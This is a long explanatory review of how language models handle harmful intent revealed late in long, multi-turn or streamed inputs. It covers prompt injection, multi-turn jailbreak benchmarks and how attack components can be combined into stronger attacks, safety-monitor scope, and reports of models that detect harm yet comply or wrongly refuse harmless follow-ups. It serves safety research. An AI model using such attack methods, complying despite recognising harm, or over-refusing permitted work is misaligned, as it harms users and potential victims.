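# How language models handle harmful intent that appears late in long or streamed inputs

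## What it means for harm to appear late

Late-revealed harm is harm, or harmful intent, that becomes visible only after a language model has read much of its input or has begun to act. A language model is a program that continues a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that would hurt someone. As Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Refusals Fail*, researchers long used short prompts to test whether models decline such requests. People now give models whole case files, conversations that go on for days, and tasks in which the model opens one web page or file after another, and harmful content may appear far into any of these.

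Suppose a user asks an agent, a model that can operate other software to carry out a task, to assemble addresses for a delivery route. The request is ordinary, so the agent starts work. Partway through, a message shows that the user is looking for a person who fled from them. The agent was right to help until then, but it may not notice that the message changes the meaning of the task, or it may notice and carry on anyway.

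### How a model takes in text

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In a teaching example from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, the word "Hi" becomes the single token 13347. For the Claude models of 2025, Anthropic said the average token was about 3.5 characters of English, though the figure varies with the language and the model.

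The context window is all the text a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of about 2,000 tokens, enough for a newspaper article. The current Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* all have windows of a million tokens. The documentation page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000. At 3.5 characters a token, a million tokens would fill well over a thousand printed pages.

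A conversation fills this window in turns, each of which is one message from the user or the model. The model retains nothing between turns, so each time the user writes, the software resends the earlier conversation with the new message at the end. The model's reply then becomes part of the next input. Tool results also become part of the input. A model cannot open a web page by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation, whether it is a page, a file or the output of a program. An agent repeats this cycle until it has finished the task.

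The model writes its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction*, a survey of models that handle streamed data, express this as a product. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a reply *Y* of *N* tokens, given an input *X* of *M* tokens, is

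$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P\big(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1},\; x_1, \ldots, x_{\phi(t)}\big)$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* of the reply, and *φ(t)* is the number of input tokens the model has received by the time it writes that token. In an ordinary chatbot, *φ(t)* equals *M* for every *t*, because the model processes the entire input before it writes anything. A sentence at the end of a million-token input therefore enters into the computation of the reply's first token, just as a sentence at the beginning does, though the late sentence may not change what the model writes.

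Early text is more likely to be lost than late text. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. Some chat products drop the oldest messages once the window is full. Anthropic also offers "compaction", which replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary, and a way to clear old tool results. So by the time a revealing message arrives, the earlier messages that give it its meaning may have been reduced to a line or removed.

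A model can also detect harm internally and help anyway. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to recognise harmful prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probes detected danger partway through the model's layers, but the model still gave a harmful answer. The work concerns models that vary the amount of computation they spend on each token, so the proportion may not carry over to others. But it does show that a model can detect harm without refusing, and this failure needs a different fix from failing to detect late harm at all.

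### What refusal training teaches

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting model continues a harmful request about as readily as any other. Refusals come mostly from later training, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's parameters until a refusal is the likely continuation. In a common variant, each request has one answer that refuses and one that complies, and training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the compliant one.

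The training examples can be very short. *TRACE* (2026), a method for making models safer in multi-turn conversations, trains on 400 single-message harmful requests. The preferred answers have a median length of 14 words, and only 222 of the 400 refusals are distinct. The training data contains no multi-turn conversations, and the paper acknowledges relying on an assumption to connect such data to its multi-turn tests. The safety data in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) has two harmless queries for every harmful one, and takes each refusal from a list of 20 templates like "I can't assist with that."

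Both are research datasets, and they are a poor guide to what the large companies do. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognise possible harmful intent from the surrounding conversation, rather than from isolated requests alone. Still, the textbook example remains a short request followed at once by a refusal, which is quite unlike long use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads the request.

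The two examples differ in when the harm appears as well as in length. In the textbook example, the request is the whole input, the harm is obvious, and the model refuses at the start of its reply. The delivery agent encounters the harm after a long stretch of useful, legitimate work, with its earlier cooperation still in the context window, so it has to stop partway through a task to refuse. Refusal training tends to act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model may have learned much more about opening with a refusal than about stopping once it has started.

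### Whose instructions, and which stream

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are easy to confuse because both use text to make a model misbehave. A jailbreak is input a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads while working for a user, who is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email of this kind that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine note about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the recipient's assistant to send an employee's name and address to another system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research into that day's emails.

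Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, addresses planted instructions according to where the text comes from. It classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Instructions inside them have no authority of their own, and the model should treat them as information to weigh. This rule doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to work for.

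Harmful intent often appears late without either attack. For example, a user might spend forty messages planning a route and then mention that one of the customers ran away from them. The user is telling the model what they want, without trying to trick it.

"Streaming" also covers two things. With streamed output, the input is complete and the reply appears on the user's screen as the model writes it, so any safety check that runs during the reply can evaluate only what has been written so far. With streamed input, the text or speech arrives piece by piece. Some systems wait for the stream to end before they answer. Others answer while it is still coming in, and for these *φ(t)* starts below *M* and grows as the reply proceeds. Tong and colleagues call this "concurrent streaming". It is the only case in which the model may start its reply, and even get halfway through it, before the revealing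 sentence arrives.

Standard text models stream only their output. Agents are a little harder to classify. Usually, an agent's model stops writing until a tool result arrives and then starts again, which gives it a new chance to change course. But OpenAI has added asynchronous tool calls to GPT-6, which let the model keep reasoning or call other tools while it waits, so a result that changes the situation may arrive in the middle of other work.

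### Four ways for harm to arrive late

The simplest case is an explicit harmful request that follows a lot of other text. For example, a user pastes in a year of genuine, harmless customer records and dispatch notes, then in the last line asks the model to find in them where a former partner who ran away now lives. The request is understandable by itself, so a researcher can give it to a model alone and again after the records, and attribute any difference in the answers to the preceding text. *Claude's Constitution* gives a shorter example, in which Anthropic wants Claude to explain how to whittle a knife but to decline if the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister.

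When a harmful purpose is spread over several turns, no single line reveals it. Suppose a user planning parcel deliveries asks for addresses in one county, then for only the households that arrived since the spring, and later drops the parcels from the plan. Along the way, the user mentions that one customer changed her number after an argument. A dispatcher might have a good reason to send any one of these messages, but together they show a search for one woman. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines this structure in picture stories, where a hateful meaning builds up across a sequence of prompts and images, so checking any one of them is not enough. It recommends keeping the user's inputs in order and judging their accumulated meaning before generating each new picture. Even that may be too narrow because, as OpenAI notes, the warning sign and the later request may fall in separate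 conversations.

Harm can also come from a third party through a tool. Suppose the user in the delivery example is an honest dispatcher, and the agent opens a supplier's web page where a stranger has planted an instruction to look up a particular woman and send her address elsewhere. This is an indirect prompt injection. The agent should disregard the instruction, preferably tell the dispatcher about it, and finish the route. Suppose instead that the agent opens the customer file and finds a note that a court has forbidden the user to contact one of the people on the list. This note is evidence about the user, not an attack, and finishing the route would now be wrong. A model that has learned only to ignore whatever looks odd in a tool result would correctly ignore the planted instruction but would also ignore the court order.

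In the remaining case, the harm becomes apparent only after the reply or action has begun. The request and the files looked normal, but as the agent writes, the "route" turns out to have a single stop, and the draft lists one woman's new address next to the hours when she is at home. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal activations while it generates text, addresses roughly this sort of harm, which is implicit in the direction of a reply before any single phrase reveals it. Stopping late is better than not stopping, but it doesn't remove the words already on the screen or undo the effects of any action the agent has taken. Hadeliya and colleagues worry about such delayed refusals in agents because an agent may already have gathered the information or called outside services by the time it declines. Only a small share of the refusals in their tests came late.

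Refusing every request that might turn out to be harmful would avoid all four cases, but it would also mean refusing to plan deliveries. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, and nearly all the people who ask for help with a delivery route have parcels to deliver. Anthropic also accepts that a model behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of what it knows, even when that information later proves false. The assessment changes once a message reveals that the user is hunting for a person who fled. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not assist "someone who has clearly displayed an intention to harm others", and it counts privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude has to weigh. Whether this user has "clearly displayed" such an intention is debatable, since they may have threatened no one, but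 the risk to the person in hiding is still serious.

Later text can also show that a user's intent is harmless. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests 14 models on queries that look harmful but are not. It compares a model's first answer with its answers after the user explains the harmless purpose, and with its answers over several turns in which the user objects without explaining. Another condition states the purpose in the opening prompt, to show what the model would have provided had there been no doubt. In the delivery example, a user might ask where a particular woman has moved, then say three messages later that they drive for a pharmacy and have her medicine in the van. The agent should then reconsider any suspicion of the user, but it usually cannot check the story, and a person hunting for her could type the same words.

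## Setting the standard and designing the test

Counting a model's mistakes on a test requires an answer key. The right response to a short, obviously harmful request is to refuse, but when a delivery task turns into a search for a woman in hiding, the right response depends on what the input has revealed so far and who wrote the text that revealed it.

### What the model should do

If a user pastes in a year of dispatch notes and asks in the last line where a former partner now lives, the model should refuse, as it would if the user had sent only the question. Anthropic's constitution supports refusing even if the user makes no threat, because it lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh.

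OpenAI has a sharper rule for users who do announce harmful intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy under which the model should disengage and politely decline, even if the information requested is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it. A late message can therefore change the right answer to an identically worded request. For example, asking how late a building's front desk stays open is harmless at message 3, but the model should decline the same question at message 40 if the user has since said they mean to hurt someone who lives there.

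OpenAI's general guidance on model behaviour, the Model Spec, also treats context as evidence of intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in practice and complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about hard cases. Test scenarios can have the same flaw. A model's response to a user who announces a murder reveals little about how it will treat a user who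 mentions that a customer changed her number after an argument.

When the purpose emerges over several turns and stays uncertain, refusing the whole task would fail many honest dispatchers, and completing it could expose someone. Yuan and colleagues trained models to aim for a "safe completion", which is help that stays within the safety policy, such as a general explanation without the details needed to do harm. In the delivery example, the model could put the stops the user has supplied in a sensible order but decline to look up a customer who has moved.

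OpenAI developed this method because its earlier models had learned either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on how the user's intent looked. Its o3 model gave detailed technical instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the prompt read like an engineering question, and refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. In the newer training, a model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that offers an alternative. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. One scoring model rates how well answer *i* complies with the safety policy, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and another rates how helpful it is, *h<sub>i</sub>*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

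$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Suppose a full answer rates 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety. Its reward is the product, 0.09. A bare refusal might rate 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A partial answer that rates 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT. The model trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. But the graders labelled intent from the prompt alone and scored only the finished answer, so the results don't show whether such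 a model will change its approach once it has started to help.

An agent that learns halfway through a task that it is helping a stalker should stop before taking another step that would add to the harm, and tell the user that it has stopped. Its earlier steps were not necessarily wrong. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on this principle. The benchmark puts an agent in a simulated workplace, with conversations that average 14.7 turns, and evaluates each action by the rules and facts in force when the agent takes it. An action that was fine at the start can become prohibited because an approval has expired, the recipient has changed or new information has appeared. For the delivery agent, address lookups are correct before the message that reveals the user's intent, and the first lookup that serves that intent afterwards is a failure.

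An agent that encounters a planted instruction should ignore it and finish the dispatcher's route rather than stop. The answer key should require both, because an agent that ignores the instruction but abandons the route has protected the woman but still let a stranger halt the deliveries. The same test should include the court order in the customer file, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by ignoring everything unexpected.

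### How much a safety check can see

A safety check can only catch what is in the text it reads. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), which organises research on multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes three observation scopes. A turn-level check reads the current message or reply, perhaps with a little surrounding text. A session-level check reads one whole conversation, and a cross-session check links several conversations and reads them together.

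A turn-level check is enough to catch a last line that asks where a former partner lives, but it would probably pass every message from the user whose delivery plan gradually narrows to one woman. If that user asks for a county's new arrivals on Monday and returns on Thursday, in a new chat, to ask about one street, only a cross-session check can connect the two requests. Li and colleagues reach this last conclusion by analysing how such attacks work, without an experiment, but it seems hard to dispute.

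A model can usually read only one session, or less if the software has replaced early messages with a summary. If a tester marks the model wrong for missing something outside its context window, the score counts a failure of the surrounding system as a failure of the model. It is better to record what the model could read at each point and score the model on that.

Li and colleagues separate the judge that scores the test from the monitor that a company could run on real conversations. Only the judge knows what the attacker was trying to obtain, so it may recognise a harmful result that no monitor could have identified without that knowledge.

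### Building the test

Suppose a model refuses to find the former partner when the request stands alone, but complies when the request follows 100,000 tokens of dispatch notes. The input has become longer, the request has moved, and the model has read a great deal about deliveries. Any of these could be the cause. If *b* is the number of tokens before the revealing passage, *r* the number in the passage and *a* the number after it, the total length is

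$$L = b + r + a$$

Adding notes at the front raises both *b* and *L*, so this comparison can't separate the effects of position and length. To study position, the tester keeps *L* fixed and moves the passage from the beginning to the middle and then to the end. To study length, the tester keeps the passage at the same relative position, such as last, while the input grows. To study padding, the tester keeps every number the same but replaces the dispatch notes with pages of a novel or random words. With three lengths, three positions and two kinds of padding, each scenario has 18 versions.

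Adding a harmless twin for each doubles that to 36. The twin has the same history, tools and length, but its final passage is innocent, such as a request for the address of the next customer expecting a parcel. Without twins, a model that refuses everything late in a long input would look perfectly safe. Asif and colleagues built matched twins for their agent scenarios, which changed how the models compared. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a prohibited action in 4% of the adversarial conversations, compared with 7% for the open model Llama-3.3-70B, but it completed only 74% of the harmless twins, compared with 98% for Llama.

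Long inputs can also make a model worse at the task itself, and a tester who counts only harmful answers would mistake this for safety. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Havens and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on questions about documents in their input. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B rose to 0.62 at 16,000 tokens, then fell to 0.43 at 125,000. A model might therefore fail to give out the woman's address because it can't find addresses in so long an input. So the test needs an equally hard but harmless question with its answer in the same place, such as which depot handled the last parcel in March. If the model gets that wrong too, its failure to give her address is not evidence that it refused.

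Tests that use conversations need a further control, because even harmless earlier turns can change a model's answer. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) studied a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. The 60 test requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Nine models received each request in four conditions: on its own, after refusing a bigger version of it, after refusing something unrelated, and after answering a harmless question on the same topic. Asking the harmless question first made every model less willing to comply, by 17.8 percentage points on average. If Jordan had used only the harmless-question condition as the baseline, the technique's apparent effect would have changed qualitatively for five of the nine models. A test of late harm should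 likewise compare the long conversation both with the request alone and with the request after ordinary turns.

Two details of Jordan's scoring are worth copying. Two judge models from companies other than the tested model's maker scored each answer, and an answer counted as compliance only if both agreed. Jordan also recorded blocks by the provider's filters separately from the model's own refusals. A filter can stop a harmful answer the model would have given, so a combined figure would overstate how often the model refuses.

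### What to count

The commonest measure is the attack success rate. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, define it as the percentage of harmful goals for which the model produces a response that a judge accepts as achieving the goal. In a conversation, one success is usually enough. Li and colleagues write the condition as

$$\exists\, t \le N \;\text{ such that }\; s_t \ge \tau$$

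where *N* is the maximum number of turns, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the judge's score after turn *t*, and *τ* is the pass mark. An attack that succeeds at turn 3 counts the same as one that succeeds at turn 19, whatever the model does afterwards.

The non-refusal rate is the share of replies in which the model doesn't decline. It is easy to measure, but it counts wrong addresses, safe completions and requests for clarification, none of which give the attacker what they wanted. A harm score grades the content instead, often from 1 to 5, and can distinguish a general remark about public registers from a street and house number. Averaging these scores can hide how dangerous a model is. A model that scores 5 on 10% of answers and 1 on the rest has a mean of 1.4, the same as a much less dangerous model that scores 2 on 40% and 1 on the rest.

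To measure delayed refusal, a tester has to mark when the harm became visible and when the model stopped, then examine what happened in between. A refusal that comes three turns late may have done no harm, or it may have come just after the one lookup that mattered. For agents, this means reading the log of tool calls rather than relying on the agent's own account. Asif and colleagues check which actions the agent executed and what those actions changed, so an agent that announces a refusal after sending the file still fails. They also measure the reverse, where an agent refuses at first but gives in when the user persists. This was rare in the strongest models and more common in weaker ones.

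The most demanding measure is whether the model behaves appropriately throughout a conversation. The model must help before the harm appears, change its response when it does, and not change back under pressure. Each turn is judged on what the model could read by then. Asif and colleagues come close to this by giving every conversation one of five outcomes: the agent completes a permitted task, the agent refuses a prohibited one, the agent carries out a prohibited action, the agent refuses something it should have done, or a technical fault leaves the conversation unresolved.

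A refusal in the final turn doesn't show that a model was safe in the earlier ones. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, presented in 2026) labelled every turn of 450 conversations, 6,750 turns in all, with three small models that write out their reasoning before answering. It labelled the reasoning and the visible answer separately as safe or unsafe. A model could adopt an unsafe position early and defend it for the rest of the conversation, yet have a final-turn refusal rate that looked the same as that of a robustly safe model. Sometimes a model identified the violation in its reasoning and committed it in its answer anyway. All the conversations came from one scenario, with one small model as the attacker, so the work doesn't establish how often large commercial models do this.

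### How small error rates add up

A model that behaves safely in 99% of turns sounds reliable. Over a conversation of 20 turns, the chance that every turn is safe is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one conversation in five contains an unsafe turn. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts. If an attack works 10% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in ten tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

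Both calculations assume that the rate stays constant and that turns or attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next.

Turns in a conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next. If 1% of turns are unsafe, 20-turn conversations contain 0.2 unsafe turns on average. If no conversation has more than one unsafe turn, 20% of conversations contain one and 80% are fully safe. If the unsafe turns are instead concentrated in conversations that are unsafe throughout, only 1% of conversations are affected. The share of fully safe conversations can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 99%, and the 82% that results from assuming independence is close to the pessimistic end. Kasu and colleagues observed some clustering in models that repeated an unsafe output for the rest of the conversation. When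 this happens, a per-turn rate makes failures seem more widespread and less severe than they are.

Repeated attempts also succeed less often than the formula predicts. In tests by Asif and colleagues, GPT-4o failed 23% of the time when they ran each configuration once. Over five runs, it failed at least once in 42% of configurations, compared with the 73% expected if the runs were independent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 3% to 8%, compared with an expected 14%. This is probably because a model fails easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. In the extreme case, where an attack always works on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, making ten attempts at each goal instead of one would not raise the success rate.

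The 65% is an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats the same thing, but one who learns from each refusal can do better. When Asif and colleagues let their simulated user read the agent's previous reply before writing the next message, failures rose for all 13 models, including from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o.

A fair comparison between multi-turn and single-message attacks gives both the same number of attempts. An attacker with 20 turns has up to 20 chances to get a harmful answer, so the single-message attacker should get 20 chances too. Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds once the number of attempts is equal.

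Zhang and colleagues show how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. They took five published multi-turn attacks, each of which its inventors had tested with their own budget and their own judge. The generous setting followed the original papers and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The restricted setting gave every attack at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. They also rescored the results, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5, in percent:

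| Attack | Original budget and judge | Ten exchanges, original judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo moves from last place to second. Foot-In-The-Door drops from second to last, almost entirely because of its lenient judge. ActorBreaker owed much of its success to a large budget. Requiring three judges to agree probably misses some real successes, so the last column doesn't give the true rate either, but it holds all five attacks to the same standard.

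After controlling for budget and judge, Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of an attack matter most to its success. They divided each attack into a general strategy, a message writer, a rewriter for failed messages, a rule for when to continue, retry or stop, and the judge that supplies feedback. Starting from Crescendo, they swapped in components from the other attacks one at a time. Changing the message writer made the largest difference, while changing the rewriter or the stopping rule made a moderate one. They then combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rewriter and stopping rule, and the new attack beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 models. They used a single judge to score that last comparison, so part of the gain may come from satisfying that particular judge.

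### Mistaken refusals

False alarms are the other error, and they can continue after the message that triggered them. For *The Violation State* (2026), DeVilling ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT in November 2025, when it used GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked property photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT correctly declined, and it also declined to make a clean recreation of the room. It then refused 116 of 120 requests for unrelated pictures, such as a coffee cup on a table. In the ten control conversations, it produced all 40 pictures. A request for a short computer program succeeded every time, so the problem affected only images.

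However, the control conversations contained no uploaded photograph, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the refusal or the photograph caused the effect. Uploading the same photograph with a harmless question would have separated the two possible causes. The 120 requests came from only 30 conversations, so they were not independent. The result is just as clear when counted by conversation, since ChatGPT refused at least three of the four pictures in each one. DeVilling makes no claim about the mechanism, which could be the model or a filter attached to the image generator.

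Other models react less strongly, or in the opposite direction. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave seven open models legitimate tasks after up to 20 earlier refusals in the context. With 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 0.8%. In Jordan's experiment, an unrelated refusal made five of the nine models significantly less willing to answer the next question, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but made Claude Opus 5 more willing, by 16.8 points. Since a harmless opening question also lowered willingness, some of the drop may come from having any earlier turn, or from the change of subject.

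After a user reveals harmful intent, a model should remain suspicious of related requests. If a user has said that they are looking for someone who fled, the model should be suspicious when they ask again for her street under another pretext, but not when they ask for a picture of a coffee cup. A test can check both behaviors by following each justified refusal with a related request and an unrelated harmless one.

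Long inputs can also trigger safeguards when no one has asked for anything harmful. In 2024, Leng and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet often declined trivia questions on copyright grounds, especially with longer inputs. One question was about who played a character in a British sitcom. Google's filters blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro on more and more questions as the input grew, even though the questions and documents came from Wikipedia. Leng and colleagues speculated that developers had not included long inputs when they trained these safeguards. Both models are now several generations old, but two problems with the study's scoring remain relevant. The study left blocked questions out of its accuracy figures, so Gemini's good results at two million tokens cover only the questions that got through. Its "refusal" category also included replies that the answer was not in the documents, which can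 be an honest mistake or a failure to find the answer.

Combining the two errors in one score requires deciding how much each matters. The overall safety score that Asif and colleagues report matches the geometric mean of the percentage of conversations without a prohibited action and the percentage of legitimate tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.6 has 96 and 72, which gives 83.1, and Llama-3.3-70B has 93 and 97, which gives 95.0. Llama therefore ranks well above Opus, although it carried out prohibited actions nearly twice as often. A delivery company might accept that ranking even though the woman in hiding would not.

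## Testing long inputs made of harmless text

When an explicit harmful request comes at the end of a year of dispatch notes, the length or subject of the notes seems to be a bigger concern than the request's position. When researchers moved such a request around a long input, models refused it more often at the end than at the beginning. Length alone raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others. Text on the same subject as the request usually reduced refusals more than unrelated text did.

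### Length

Hadeliya and colleagues tested how input length affects agents, using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. The tools are simulated, so nothing reaches the outside world. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and each task comes in four wordings. The researchers chose the wording that spells out the steps and names the first tool to use, so that if an agent failed when padding was added, the task's difficulty was unlikely to be the reason. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

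The researchers added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, either before the task or straight after it. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The four models were GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. They recorded whether the agent refused and gave each run a harm score from 0 to 1 for how much of the task the agent completed.

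With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell sharply from about 80%, but Hadeliya and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the fall. In their abstract, they put the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, but in their results they write that it halved, which would leave it near 40%. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this set-up. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often and its harm score rose a little. Its refusal rate then rose sharply as the input approached its context limit.

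The models also became worse at the work. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, so by the time it had stopped refusing many harmful tasks, it could no longer carry them out. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its harm score fell to about a third of its original value. A rough calculation can show whether refusals and lost ability are enough to explain that second fall. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse went from 95% to 60%, and its ability halved, so the harm score should have changed by a factor of

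$$\frac{0.60}{0.95} \times \frac{0.40}{0.80} \approx 0.32$$

This estimate is close to the observed third. It ignores partial credit for tasks the agent abandoned, and the model may also have refused some harmless tasks, but it suggests no other large effect is involved.

A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily being more cautious. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Few users would send 200,000 random tokens, and a model might refuse because it can't make sense of the input. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability continued to fall.

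The scoring also makes the models harder to compare. GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright, and the small model that judged refusals missed these replies, so the researchers used a stronger judge with revised instructions for GPT-5. They also accessed some models through an intermediary service, whose filters may have added refusals.

All these refusal rates come from inputs that put the harmful task before the padding, so they don't show how models treat harm that comes late. Hadeliya and colleagues tested the effect of the task's position only on the harm scores of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. The scores held up at longer input lengths when the task came after the padding, probably because the agent didn't have to connect its instructions to its actions across a long gap. Higher harm scores here may only mean that the agent followed instructions better,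 so they aren't evidence of weaker refusal.

The comparison between kinds of padding has the same weakness. GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was highest with fiction, followed by related passages and random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. An agent that loses track of its own task among dozens of others will also do less harm.

The few delayed refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool, perhaps for a search that looked acceptable by itself. Their share grew with the amount of padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long inputs make models worse at detecting harm early. These agents had the harmful task from the start, so every delayed refusal came later than it should have.

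### Position

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 80 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and placed each at several points in a 20,000-token input. The rest of the input was harmless text on a related subject. The non-refusal rate was the share of replies that didn't open with a stock phrase of refusal. The attack success rate was the share that a classifier judged to have done what the request asked.

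For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate and the attack success rate both fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning of the input to the end. Qwen2.5-7B also gave more harmful answers when the request came first than when it came last, but it gave the fewest when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the input. It also refused least in that range. Shah and colleagues think that the model often missed the request there, so it neither declined nor helped. That range would therefore look the most dangerous to someone who counted only refusals and the safest to someone who counted only harmful answers.

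The researchers found the same pattern in a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. Every type of attack they tried succeeded less often when they moved the harmful goal from the beginning of the agent's instructions to the end and left the rest unchanged.

Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a model gives more weight to nearby tokens as it writes, so a request just before the reply has more influence on whether the model refuses. The other is that safety training usually shows a refusal immediately after a harmful request. A request at the end of a long input fits that pattern, but one at the beginning is thousands of tokens away from the reply. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because moving the request changes both its distance from the reply and its resemblance to the training examples. If the second explanation is right, teaching a model to refuse across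 long gaps should remove most of the effect.

Elsewhere, the paper suggests that models give late instructions less priority than early ones, which is almost the opposite of its first explanation. That fits the lower attack success rate but not the refusals. A model that neglected late requests should overlook them, as Qwen2.5 seems to have done with requests in the middle of the input, yet Llama-3.1 refused late requests more often.

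They also varied the amount of harmless text, keeping the harmful request at the beginning, where it was most likely to succeed. As the text grew, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose only from 23% to 29%, or about five more successes among 80 requests, which could be chance. Mistral-7B refused less as the input grew, but its attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because it was losing the ability to answer.

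*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a little more evidence about position. The benchmark pairs 1,543 problematic instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words, and tests each instruction once before the document and once after it. In two examples the paper discusses, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B gave an unsafe answer when the instruction came first and a safe one when it came last. This agrees with Shah and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues selected the examples, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

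An explicit request is therefore not harder for a model to notice just because it comes last. Shah and colleagues recommend that software for long documents put the user's question at the end for this reason. For the user with the dispatch notes, the model may be most likely to refuse the request when it is on the last line.

### The subject of the padding

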